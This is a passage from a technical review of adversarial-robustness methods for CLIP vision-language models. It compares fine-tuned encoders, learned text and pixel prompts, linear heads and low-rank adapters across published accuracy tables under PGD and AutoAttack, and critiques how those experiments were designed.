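|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing (original CLIP) | 59.98 | 17.38 |
| TeCoA | Image encoder | 46.99 | 26.96 |
| TeCoA | Visual prompt | 28.50 | 18.27 |
| PMG-AFT | Image encoder | 55.71 | 31.95 |
| PMG-AFT | Visual prompt | 36.03 | 22.74 |

Training a prompt instead of fine-tuning the encoder lowers robust accuracy by about 9 points and clean accuracy by 18 to 20 points, whichever loss is used. PMG-AFT's loss raises robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points with either kind of training. The trained part therefore matters more here than the loss, and a prompt trained with PMG-AFT's loss is still less robust than an encoder fine-tuned with the other loss.

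With TeCoA's loss, the prompt provides hardly any defence. It lowers clean accuracy by 31 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.89 points, and on 8 of the 16 datasets it is less robust than the original CLIP.

But the prompts did well on TinyImageNet, the dataset they were trained on. The next table shows it separately from the average of the other 15 datasets, which was calculated from the published figures and rounded.

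| Loss | Trained part | TinyImageNet: clean / robust (%) | Other 15 datasets: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Image encoder | 49 / 19 | 47 / 27 |
| TeCoA | Visual prompt | 45 / 19 | 27 / 18 |
| PMG-AFT | Image encoder | 47 / 15 | 56 / 33 |
| PMG-AFT | Visual prompt | 52 / 21 | 35 / 23 |

On TinyImageNet, the prompt scores about the same as fine-tuning when both use TeCoA's loss, and higher when both use PMG-AFT's. Most of the published TinyImageNet percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512. If the test set was that small, differences of less than about 5 points could be due to chance, so it is safest to treat the two as tied. Fine-tuning's overall advantage comes entirely from the other datasets. Training on CIFAR100 instead of TinyImageNet produced the same pattern.

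The paper appears to misprint the clean PCAM accuracy of each fine-tuned encoder, giving the same figure as for StanfordCars. The clean averages still seem reliable, because they would be correct if the true PCAM accuracies were about 54% for TeCoA and 58% for PMG-AFT, both plausible for a dataset with two classes.

### Why the prompts lost more clean accuracy

The prompts learned TinyImageNet about as well as the whole encoder did but failed on other datasets, so overfitting seems a better explanation for their lower accuracy than a lack of capacity. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the lower accuracy to the smaller number of trained parameters.

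A prompt with few parameters can still change CLIP a great deal. This prompt alters every pixel of every image and adds 100 learned tokens to the 50 that a ViT-B/32 normally processes. If a token spread its attention evenly over all 150, two thirds of that attention would go to the learned tokens. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from exactly the original CLIP and changes it gradually.

The learning rate was 40 for the prompts and 0.00005 for fine-tuning. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the gradient for a pixel value can be tiny. With a gradient of 0.00001, a rate of 40 would change the value by 0.0004 per step, about a tenth of a brightness level, but 2,500 such steps in the same direction would take a pixel from black to white. The paper also gives only one rate for the whole prompt, although pixel values and tokens may need very different ones.

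The prompt loses much more clean accuracy on some datasets than on others. With TeCoA's training loss, it reaches 74.41% on STL-10, compared with 89.25% for fine-tuning, but only 3.32% on StanfordCars, compared with 37.89%. TinyImageNet's images are only 64 pixels wide before enlargement, and those in STL-10 and the two CIFAR datasets are also small. The prompt may have adapted to blurry images at the expense of sharp ones, or it may have destroyed fine detail in general, which matters more for telling apart 196 models of car than for telling a ship from a horse.

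Better tuning could probably recover some of the lost accuracy, but how much is unclear because Wang and colleagues don't report results for other learning rates. When Schlarmann and colleagues raised FARE's learning rate tenfold, average clean accuracy on other datasets fell by about 4 points. That is far less than the 18-point gap here, though a prompt may be more sensitive to the learning rate.

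TeCoA's loss may also work poorly for prompts, since Zhou and colleagues' joint prompts did much better with a loss that included clean images. A fairer comparison with fine-tuning would tune the prompt's learning rate separately for each loss, choosing it by robust accuracy and by clean accuracy on datasets outside the training data.

### Text prompts, pixel prompts and linear heads

Li and colleagues used the same frozen TeCoA encoder for every method, comparing APT with pixel prompts and with a linear head trained on attacked images. The table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255, both averaged over 11 datasets. With hand-written prompts, the same encoder reaches 33.0% clean and 10.3% robust accuracy.

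| Images per class | Pixel prompt | Linear head | APT, shared context | APT, class-specific context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
| All | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

With one image per class, the linear head has by far the lowest clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy is lower than that of hand-written prompts but slightly higher than that of APT's class-specific context. With 16 images per class, the head has the highest robust accuracy of the four. With all the training images, it matches the class-specific context in robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower.

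The head starts poorly because it discards the text encoder, and with it everything CLIP learned about the class names. With one image per class on StanfordCars, it has to learn about 100,000 weights from 196 images. APT only has to adjust class vectors that already work fairly well.

A linear head could in principle learn exactly the same class vectors as APT and make the same predictions. So the text prompt's advantage with little data comes from its restrictions, which rule out most of the bad solutions that a head could learn. The restrictions help less as the amount of data grows.

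ImageNet is an exception to the trend, because the linear head did much worse than APT even with 100 images per class. Training for 50 epochs instead of 20 made no difference. With 16 images per class, the head reached 31.92% clean and 12.90% robust accuracy on ImageNet, while a shared context of four vectors reached 40.80% and 12.33%. TeCoA had already fitted the encoder to ImageNet's hand-written class vectors, so discarding them probably lowers accuracy more there than on other datasets.

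The difference in clean accuracy also depends on the type of encoder. With 16 images per class at 1/255, the linear head reaches 66.4% on a ViT-B/32 and the class-specific context reaches 66.6%. On a ResNet-50, an older design that uses convolutions instead of attention, Li and colleagues measured 50.14% for the head and 60.21% for APT. Robust accuracy differed by less than 2 points on both encoders.

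Pixel prompts are the weakest option once there are several images per class. With all the training data and a perturbation size of 4/255, they improve robust accuracy over hand-written prompts by only 2.8 points, while APT improves it by 14.5 points with a shared context and 16.7 with a class-specific one.

A shortage of parameters can't explain this, because the pixel prompt has either about as many parameters as the shared context or far more. Li and colleagues say they chose a pixel prompt of size 52 to match the shared context, which has 8,192 parameters. A square of 52 by 52 pixels would have 8,112, but they also describe the prompt as padding, and a frame 52 pixels wide would have 107,328.

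The training attack is a more likely cause, because it is computed without the pixel prompt. With 16 images per class, the pixel prompt gains 1 point of robust accuracy over hand-written prompts, and APT's shared context gains only 2 points when its training attack is computed without the learned prompt. Much of the difference between text and pixel prompts may therefore come from how Li and colleagues trained them. A better test would train the pixel prompt against attacks on the prompted image.

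The training schedules differ too. Outside ImageNet, APT made 50 to 200 passes over the data, and the other two methods made 20 to 100. Extra passes didn't help the linear head on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues don't report the same check for the other datasets or for pixel prompts.

Li and colleagues also added a pixel prompt to a shared context that was already trained. With all the training data, robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 25.3% and clean accuracy fell from 54.9% to 54.2%. They call the two methods complementary, but a gain of half a point is weak evidence for that.

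### Results under stronger attacks

All comparisons so far use PGD. Both groups also ran AutoAttack on some of their models, and the drop in robust accuracy varied greatly.

| Model | Radius | PGD steps | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1/255 | 10 | 17.38 | 1.74 |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 10 | 26.96 | 10.33 |
| PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 10 | 31.95 | 17.91 |
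| TeCoA encoder, hand-written prompts | 4/255 | 100 | 10.34 | 8.55 |
| TeCoA encoder, APT with shared context | 4/255 | 100 | 24.76 | 19.69 |
| TeCoA encoder, APT with class-specific context | 4/255 | 100 | 27.05 | 22.47 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP loses 90% of its measured robust accuracy, TeCoA loses 62% and PMG-AFT loses 44%. In Li and colleagues' tests, every model loses between 17% and 20%, so their PGD was evidently much closer to the strongest available attack than Wang and colleagues' was.

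On PCAM, the ten-step PGD attack barely lowered the original CLIP's accuracy, from 53.40% on clean images to 51.61%, while AutoAttack cut it to 0.16%. One possible cause is that the PGD formula Wang and colleagues give leaves out the sign function. Without it, small gradients produce small steps, and ten of them may not change the image much. The formula may be a simplified version of what they ran, though.

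The drop was much smaller on the training dataset, TinyImageNet, where TeCoA's robust accuracy fell from 19.33% under PGD to 16.99%. On CIFAR10 it fell from 40.82% to 9.96%. PGD therefore overstated robustness mainly on the datasets where fine-tuning outperformed prompt tuning.

Wang and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on their visual prompts, so the size of that advantage under a strong attack is unknown. Under PGD, the prompt trained with TeCoA's loss scored less than a point above a model whose accuracy drops almost to zero under AutoAttack. The prompt's accuracy could drop almost as far, or the prompt could have some real robustness that wasn't visible under the weak PGD attack.

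APT's advantage over hand-written prompts holds up better. With a shared context, it shrinks from 14.4 points under PGD to 11.1 under AutoAttack, and with a class-specific context from 16.7 to 13.9. Li and colleagues also used an attack based on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which targets the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. Under this attack, the two versions of APT kept 22.17% and 24.69% accuracy, between their PGD and AutoAttack results. Li and colleagues didn't repeat these tests for the linear head or the pixel prompt. The half-point difference between the linear head and APT was therefore measured only under PGD, and could easily reverse under another attack.

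### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters change the encoder's weights, as fine-tuning does, but have few trainable parameters, like a prompt. They could help show which of these properties matters. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. With $r = 2$, a matrix of 768 by 768 weights needs 3,072 trained numbers instead of 589,824. $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to CLIP.

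Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, put adapters with $r = 2$ in both the image encoder and the text encoder. Their method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, therefore moves the image embeddings and the class vectors together. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take the perturbation left over from the previous step.
2. Average the gradient of the loss over a batch of images, move the perturbation in that direction and clip it to the allowed radius. Repeat this $\tau$ times.
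3. Add the perturbation to the images and update $A$ and $B$ to reduce the loss.

As published, the algorithm uses one perturbation for the whole batch, while TeCoA and APT find a separate one for each image. A shared perturbation can't be tailored to each image, so it is a weaker attack to train against. Ghiasvand and colleagues partly make up for this with a large training radius of 10, presumably 10/255.

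The table gives their ImageNet results for a ViT-B/16, with 20-step PGD at a radius of 2. Ordinary adapters are trained only on clean images.

| Images per class | Ordinary adapters: clean / robust (%) | AdvCLIP-LoRA, $\tau = 1$: clean / robust (%) | AdvCLIP-LoRA, $\tau = 10$: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.24 / 4.73 | 56.02 / 17.10 | 42.88 / 22.38 |
| 4 | 71.52 / 5.12 | 67.81 / 37.74 | 65.93 / 45.07 |
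| 16 | 73.41 / 5.51 | 72.03 / 30.24 | 67.00 / 57.56 |

With 16 images per class and ten updates, the adapters gain 52 points of robust accuracy and lose 6 points of clean accuracy. That would be remarkable. Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA encoder reached 53.2% on ImageNet at 1/255 after training on the full dataset, which has about 80 times as many images. Their encoder was a smaller model, a ViT-B/32, but the attack radius was also smaller.

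There is good reason to doubt that the adapters are this robust, because the PGD test probably misses many adversarial examples. Under the same PGD attack, the model with ordinary, undefended adapters kept 31.05% accuracy on Caltech101. Schlarmann and colleagues' stronger attacks at 2/255 reduced an undefended CLIP to an average accuracy of 0.0% on 13 datasets. Ghiasvand and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack.

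They also prove that the training converges, but this is little evidence of robustness. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which would mean that each model has a single worst perturbation and no other local maxima. Neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption. Even when it holds, the theorem only guarantees that training reaches a point where the gradient is small, and the loss could still be high there.

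Ghiasvand and colleagues report that their adapters outperform APT, FAP and ER-APT. They took the prompt results from Jia and colleagues' paper without retraining those methods. The training attack therefore differs along with the trained part, so the comparison can't show whether adapters are better than prompts.

### Comparing figures from different papers

The undefended model's scores help show how far results from different papers can be compared. At a radius of 1/255, the original ViT-B/32 averages 0.3% robust accuracy in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, 4.26% in Zhou and colleagues' and 17.38% in Wang and colleagues'. The model is the same, so the differences come from the datasets and the attacks. A defence that scores 18% could therefore be a clear success in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests but barely better than no defence in Wang and colleagues'.

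The main experiments also differ in most of the other settings that matter:

| Experiment | Training images | Starting encoder | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All of TinyImageNet | Standard ViT-B/32 | 10-step PGD at 1/255 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 image per class up to all, from each of 11 datasets | TeCoA ViT-B/32 | 100-step PGD at 1/255 and 4/255 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 16 images per class | Standard ViT-B/32 | PGD at 1/255 |
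| Ghiasvand and colleagues | 1 to 16 images per class, from each of 8 datasets | Standard ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | 20-step PGD at 2/255 |

The training set alone can change how much a method appears to help. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* reports that TeCoA raises robust accuracy by an average of over 31 points on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. When Wang and colleagues trained TeCoA on TinyImageNet and tested it on a similar collection, the gain was 9.6 points. Their weak attack explains part of the difference, because the undefended model already scored high against it. But even under AutoAttack, the gain was only 8.6 points.

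The training radius matters as much as the test radius. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses figures from an earlier paper to compare encoders fine-tuned at two radii. All are ViT-B/32 models tested against ten-step PGD at 4/255, and the averages cover five datasets.

| Method | Trained at 1/255: clean / robust (%) | Trained at 4/255: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.77 / 9.47 | 47.77 / 12.95 |
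| PMG-AFT | 53.29 / 11.41 | 50.79 / 15.14 |
| FARE | 59.08 / 3.35 | 57.75 / 6.53 |

Training at the larger radius adds 3 to 4 points of robust accuracy to each method. PMG-AFT beats TeCoA when both train at the same radius, but TeCoA trained at 4/255 beats PMG-AFT trained at 1/255. A paper that compared one encoder from each column could therefore reverse the ranking. The comparison doesn't include any adversarially trained prompts, so it doesn't show how they rank against fine-tuning.

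Of APT's 27.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, 10.3 points were already present in the starting encoder because of TeCoA's fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also used a different robust encoder for each radius, which is why hand-written prompts have 45.2% clean accuracy in their tests at 1/255 and only 33.0% at 4/255. Their experiment measures how much a prompt adds to a fine-tuned encoder. Comparing that with more fine-tuning would also require training the whole TeCoA encoder further on each of the 11 datasets, using the same images.

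## Accuracy on datasets and classes not seen in training

On datasets outside its training data, FARE keeps more of CLIP's clean accuracy than TeCoA does and is about as robust. Prompts trained on ImageNet change average accuracy on other datasets by only a point or two. Text prompts trained on a small set of classes usually make CLIP worse at recognising other classes, with or without an attack. ΔCLIP, an encoder trained on attacked images from the web, has the highest accuracy on new data, but it is also larger than the other models.

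### FARE and TeCoA on 13 datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues trained each ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet and tested it on 13 other datasets. The averages are:

| Encoder | Clean (%) | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
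| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

When FARE and TeCoA are both trained at radius 2/255, FARE's clean accuracy is 7 points higher and its robust accuracy at that radius is half a point lower. The gap in robust accuracy comes from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, whose classes TeCoA was trained on. Without those two datasets, the methods are effectively tied in robust accuracy, at 42.3% for FARE and 42.1% for TeCoA.

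TeCoA has higher robust accuracy than FARE on ImageNet (62.3% versus 46.1%) because it trains on ImageNet's labels. Almost none of that 16-point lead carries over to other datasets.

FARE does worse when the attack exceeds its training radius. When trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, it scores 6.5 points below TeCoA. But FARE trained at 4/255 beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 in all three columns, so a larger training radius closes the gap while keeping FARE's clean accuracy slightly higher.

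The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the results for the encoders trained at 2/255, with attacks at the same radius:

| Dataset | Standard: clean (%) | TeCoA: clean / robust (%) | FARE: clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.3 | 96.1 / 88.7 | 98.5 / 90.1 |
| OxfordPets | 93.2 | 80.0 / 69.7 | 91.1 / 68.3 |
| Flowers102 | 79.2 | 51.8 / 27.6 | 70.6 / 31.2 |
| StanfordCars | 77.9 | 50.1 / 22.2 | 70.5 / 26.0 |
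| FGVCAircraft | 31.8 | 14.0 / 5.8 | 26.7 / 5.9 |
| EuroSAT | 62.6 | 26.1 / 12.8 | 25.4 / 6.2 |

TeCoA loses the most accuracy on datasets with many similar classes, such as car models or flower species. FARE avoids most of that loss, but its clean accuracy on EuroSAT drops by 37 points, almost half of its total loss across the 13 datasets. Under attack, FARE scores 6.2% on EuroSAT, below the 10% expected from random guessing among the ten classes.

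FARE's loss keeps the new embeddings close to the original ones only on the training images, which come from ImageNet and are mostly ordinary photographs. Satellite images are probably too different from these for their embeddings to stay close to the originals.

PCAM, the two-class tumour dataset, distorts the averages in another way. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at both attack radii, which is what an encoder would score if it assigned every image to the same class, and no attack could lower that encoder's score. TeCoA trained at 4/255 drops to 44.0% on PCAM under the 4/255 attack, and this difference accounts for all of FARE's half-point lead in the last column of the first table. Without PCAM, both encoders average 31%.

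### Better on ImageNet, hardly better elsewhere

Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the TeCoA encoder to check that the settings they had chosen for FARE didn't put TeCoA at a disadvantage. Their version scored over 15 points higher on ImageNet than the published one, both on clean images and under attack at 1/255. Each version used 20 attack steps per training image in total.

On the 13 other datasets, the improvement nearly vanishes. All the encoders below are ViT-B/32 models, and the three defended ones trained at 1/255.

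| Encoder | Clean (%) | Robust at 1/255 (%) | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, published | 50.3 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 9.8 |
| TeCoA, retrained | 53.1 | 38.2 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| FARE | 60.5 | 38.0 | 20.1 | 2.9 |

The retrained encoder gains 2.8 points of clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore a poor predictor of robust accuracy on other data, at least for methods that train on ImageNet's labels. A paper that uses the published encoder greatly understates how well TeCoA can do on ImageNet, but represents its robustness on other data about fairly.

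FARE's accuracy again drops faster as the attack grows. It is level with TeCoA's at 1/255 but less than a third of TeCoA's at 4/255, possibly because TeCoA's loss rewards a wider gap between the scores of the correct class and the others, which takes a larger attack to close. FARE only copies the original embeddings, including the narrow gaps between their class scores.

### Prompts trained on ImageNet

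Linear heads and class-specific contexts can't be tested on new classes, because training produces no weights or context vectors for those classes. A shared context can be used with any class name.

Li and colleagues therefore tested only APT's shared context and a pixel prompt in this setting. They trained each with a TeCoA encoder on 100 images per ImageNet class at 4/255, then tested it on ten other datasets. The APT prompt had a single context vector.

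| Prompt | Clean (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA's default text | 31.4 | 10.4 |
| Hand-written for each dataset | 32.3 | 10.3 |
| Pixel prompt | 31.4 | 11.2 |
| APT, shared context | 32.5 | 12.1 |

On datasets not seen in training, APT adds 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.7 points of robust accuracy to the TeCoA baseline. The gain in clean accuracy is only 0.2 points over prompts written for each dataset, such as "a photo of a [class], a type of pet". When Li and colleagues trained APT on each dataset separately, with all the training images, the shared context raised clean accuracy by about 22 points and robust accuracy by about 14.5 points over hand-written prompts. Most of the benefit of a learned prompt is therefore specific to the dataset it was trained on.

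Robust accuracy rises on all ten datasets, but more than 40% of the total gain comes from OxfordPets, where it increases from 14.6% to 21.9%. ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds among its classes, so the classes in OxfordPets are hardly new. On Flowers102, clean accuracy falls from 31.4% to 29.1%.

A later test by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found a similar robustness gain but a drop in clean accuracy. They trained APT with 16 context vectors and 16 images per ImageNet class. On the same ten datasets, robust accuracy rose from 10.85% to 11.70% and clean accuracy fell from 33.03% to 31.45%. The longer prompt and smaller training set may both have encouraged overfitting.

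FAP's joint prompt can transfer to other datasets after training on few images, even with the standard encoder. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 16 images per ImageNet class and, on other datasets, measured 48.18% clean accuracy and 25.06% robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255. The prompt version of TeCoA reached 46.58% clean and 25.21% robust accuracy after training on all of ImageNet, but only 41.96% and 12.97% with 16 images per class.

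Li and colleagues also kept the classes the same and changed the images, so they could include linear heads and class-specific prompts. They trained each method on 16 images per ImageNet class, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
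|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 39.9 / 10.3 | 32.7 / 7.5 | 17.4 / 7.2 | 21.5 / 5.8 | 9.2 / 1.2 |
| Pixel prompt | 39.6 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 8.1 | 17.4 / 7.7 | 21.5 / 6.3 | 9.1 / 1.3 |
| Linear head | 31.9 / 12.9 | 25.6 / 9.5 | 10.0 / 5.1 | 13.3 / 4.6 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| APT, class-specific context | 37.2 / 9.5 | 28.9 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 4.8 | 15.1 / 3.6 | 7.2 / 0.6 |
| APT, shared context | 40.8 / 12.3 | 33.2 / 9.0 | 18.4 / 8.0 | 22.7 / 7.0 | 9.3 / 1.5 |

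The linear head is the most robust method on ImageNet and on the similar photographs in ImageNet-V2, but it is less robust than untrained prompts on drawings, renditions and unusual photographs. The shared context beats hand-written prompts on all five datasets, though its lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 2 points on ImageNet to 0.3 on ObjectNet.

The methods that do badly here can place each class's boundary independently, so they can fit details of the ImageNet photographs, such as typical backgrounds, that are missing from drawings. A shared context has to work for all 1,000 classes, so it is less able to fit such details.

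### New classes from the same dataset

A harder test for prompts is to train them on half of each dataset's classes (the base classes) and test them on both halves. Zhou and colleagues did this on 11 datasets with 16 training images per base class, using the standard encoder and PGD at 1/255. FAP averaged 70.52% clean and 38.05% robust accuracy on the base classes, but 49.58% and 21.86% on the new ones.

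FAP's advantage in robust accuracy over simpler joint prompts also disappears on new classes. A joint prompt trained with TeCoA's loss scored 32.37% on the base classes, almost 6 points below FAP, but its 21.61% on the new classes was within 0.25 points of FAP. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of FAP, which was 2.57 points. FAP still leads by 2.7 points in clean accuracy.

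Putting more weight on robustness in training lowers clean accuracy more on new classes than on base classes. When Zhou and colleagues raised FAP's weight $\lambda$ on the adversarial term from 1.5 to 3.5, clean accuracy fell by about 4 points on base classes and by 10 on new ones. Robust accuracy on new classes also fell by 3 points.

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues ran the same kind of test with a TeCoA encoder, also a ViT-B/32. They included the encoder with hand-written prompts as a baseline, which is important because the new classes might be harder than the base classes. ADAPT is their own text prompt, and its joint version uses FAP's arrangement of tokens. Each cell gives clean and robust accuracy.

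| Prompt | Base classes, 1/255 (%) | New classes, 1/255 (%) | Base classes, 4/255 (%) | New classes, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 54.4 / 40.1 | 55.6 / 41.6 | 44.5 / 14.6 | 42.2 / 16.1 |
| APT | 71.5 / 55.3 | 44.0 / 31.7 | 58.6 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 11.0 |
| ADAPT | 72.8 / 57.9 | 51.0 / 38.0 | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 |
| FAP | 72.4 / 57.3 | 56.6 / 43.3 | 58.0 / 28.0 | 39.8 / 16.2 |
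| ADAPT, joint | 72.2 / 56.6 | 61.2 / 45.9 | 56.8 / 28.5 | 41.4 / 17.8 |

With hand-written prompts, robust accuracy is slightly higher on the new classes than on the base classes, so the new classes are not harder. APT's training nearly doubles robust accuracy on the base classes at 4/255 but cuts it by about a third on the new ones. The same thing happened with larger and differently trained encoders. APT lowered new-class robust accuracy from 40.04% to 32.47% on a ViT-L/14 trained with TeCoA, and from 20.95% to 13.49% on a FARE encoder.

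The table also gives the closest available comparison between a prompt and a retrained encoder on unseen classes. At 1/255, the TeCoA encoder with hand-written prompts scores 41.6% on new classes. FAP with the standard encoder scored 21.9% in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used the same size of encoder, the same 11 datasets and 100-step PGD. Even on the base classes, where FAP had 16 training images per class, it scored no better than the TeCoA encoder (38.1% against 40.1%). TeCoA trained on far more images, and on all the classes of one of the 11 datasets, ImageNet, but one dataset can't explain a gap of about 20 points on new classes.

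### Why prompts overfit to the classes they see

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues tracked the loss during training on Caltech101. The loss on attacked images of the base classes, including test images, stayed level or fell, while the loss on attacked images of the new classes rose steadily, and faster than the loss on clean images did. Ordinary overfitting would also have raised the loss on test images of the base classes, so the problem lies in generalizing to new classes.

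Their explanation is that the prompt learns to rely on features that separate the base classes under attack but mean little for other classes. They illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. The classes lie 3 units apart along the horizontal coordinate, which is meaningful, and 6 units apart along the vertical coordinate, which is a shortcut. Training against attacks favours the vertical coordinate because its gap is wider, so the classifier's robust accuracy drops to zero on new data that reverse that coordinate. The example shows that such a failure is possible, but the reversal is built in, so it isn't evidence that real prompts fail for this reason.

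ADAPT adds two penalties intended to prevent this. One keeps the class vectors near those from hand-written prompts. The other pushes the prompt away from "decoy" prompts, which are trained alongside it and meant to pick up the shortcuts.

The penalty for moving away from the hand-written class vectors seems to matter most. Without it, robust accuracy on new classes at 4/255 falls from 15.65% to 12.54%. The effect of the decoys is harder to interpret. In the published algorithm, they influence the final prompt only through the penalty for resembling them, so removing the decoys should give the same result as removing that penalty, but the scores are 14.75% and 13.16%, respectively. Perhaps the run without decoys still had one. Otherwise, chance can shift these results by 1.6 points, about half the drop from removing the first penalty.

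Chen, Zhuang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new classes. Suppose hand-written prompts give an image's correct class a lead of at least $\gamma$. Let $\epsilon_{\text{sem}}$ be the farthest that any learned class vector lies from its hand-written version, $B$ the largest size of the shortcut part of an image embedding, and $\epsilon_U$ the largest shortcut part of a learned class vector. The learned prompt then classifies the image correctly if

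$$\gamma > 2\epsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\epsilon_U.$$

The proof assumes that hand-written class vectors contain no shortcuts. Even then, the guarantee covers only images that hand-written prompts already classify correctly. At 4/255, it protects at most 16.1% of new-class images against every allowed perturbation. The theorem can explain why ADAPT does less damage than APT, but not how a learned prompt could do better than a hand-written one.

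ADAPT's text prompt recovers most of the accuracy that APT loses on new classes, but it remains less accurate than hand-written prompts at both perturbation radii, 1/255 and 4/255. Only the joint version of ADAPT clearly outperforms hand-written prompts, by 5.6 points in clean accuracy and 4.3 points in robust accuracy at 1/255. Its advantage is small at 4/255. Under AutoAttack on ten of the datasets, the joint version reaches 13.79% accuracy on new classes, compared with 13.18% for hand-written prompts, 12.19% for FAP and 8.56% for APT.

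### Whether a frozen encoder generalises better

Li and colleagues argue for training prompts instead of weights partly because fine-tuning may distort what the encoder learned from its original data and so reduce its accuracy on other data. Freezing the encoder keeps that knowledge in the weights. Switching from APT's learned prompt back to a hand-written one restores the hand-written prompt's results, so a user could apply the learned prompt only to the classes it was trained on.

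Freezing the weights has not protected accuracy on new data when the prompt is in use. APT lowers clean accuracy on new classes by about 12 points at both radii. In the PMG-AFT experiments on TinyImageNet, visual prompts lost far more clean accuracy on other datasets than fine-tuning the whole encoder did. FARE updates every weight in the image encoder but loses only 6 points on average at 2/255, because its loss function keeps the embeddings close to the original ones. ADAPT's most useful penalty constrains the class vectors in much the same way.

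The variety of the training classes seems to matter as well. At 4/255, these are the changes that APT makes to new-class accuracy, relative to hand-written prompts:

| Dataset | Base classes used for training | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 500 | −6.4 | −1.2 |
| Flowers102 | 51 | −19.3 | −5.5 |
| EuroSAT | 5 | −18.9 | −17.0 |

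On EuroSAT, APT reaches 81.8% clean accuracy on the five base classes but only 12.0% on the five new ones, below the 20% expected from random guessing. A prompt tuned on 500 classes can't fit any of them as closely as a prompt tuned on five. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of classes only partly explains this result.

Most of these prompts are used with a TeCoA encoder, which had already lost much of CLIP's clean accuracy before prompt training began, so freezing the encoder can't prevent that loss.

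### Captions instead of class names

Newer fine-tuning methods such as SAFT, AdvFLYP and TRAG are designed to reduce TeCoA's dependence on a list of class names. Results for QT-AFT, which adds captions to FARE's loss, give a rough idea of how much richer text can help. Waseda and colleagues used it to train a model on ImageNet, then tested the model on 16 other datasets with AutoAttack at 4/255.

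QT-AFT averages 51.6% clean accuracy, compared with 50.3% for FARE and 43.3% for TeCoA. It also has the highest average robust accuracy of the five methods compared, and the highest robust accuracy on 12 of the 16 datasets. Among methods that don't build on FARE, PMG-AFT has the next highest published average robust accuracy, at 23.6%.

QT-AFT's gain of 1.3 points in clean accuracy over FARE is uneven across datasets. It is ahead by 7.9 points on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, and by 6.4 on CIFAR-10, but behind by 8.5 on Flowers102 and 2.7 on EuroSAT. A 50-word caption usually describes the setting of a photograph, which helps with scenes, but a captioning model may well write "a pink flower" when the dataset's label is the species.

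Waseda and colleagues' tests of caption wording support this. Captions that describe an object's properties gave more robustness than captions that only name objects. For recognising textures, where the class names are adjectives, removing nouns from the captions helped further. The best text therefore depends on the task, which is a problem for an encoder meant to work on tasks that aren't known in advance.

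Their results also include TGA-ZSR, the method whose loss SAFT builds on. On ImageNet it has 31.1% robust accuracy, similar to TeCoA's 32.8%, but on the other datasets it averages 10.3%, less than half of TeCoA's 21.8%. Its clean average is high, at 51.1%, so it would have ranked among the best in a test without a strong attack. However, some of its scores look like errors. It gets 0.2% of clean EuroSAT images right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, and it scores 15.1% on Caltech101 but 83.9% on the similar Caltech256.

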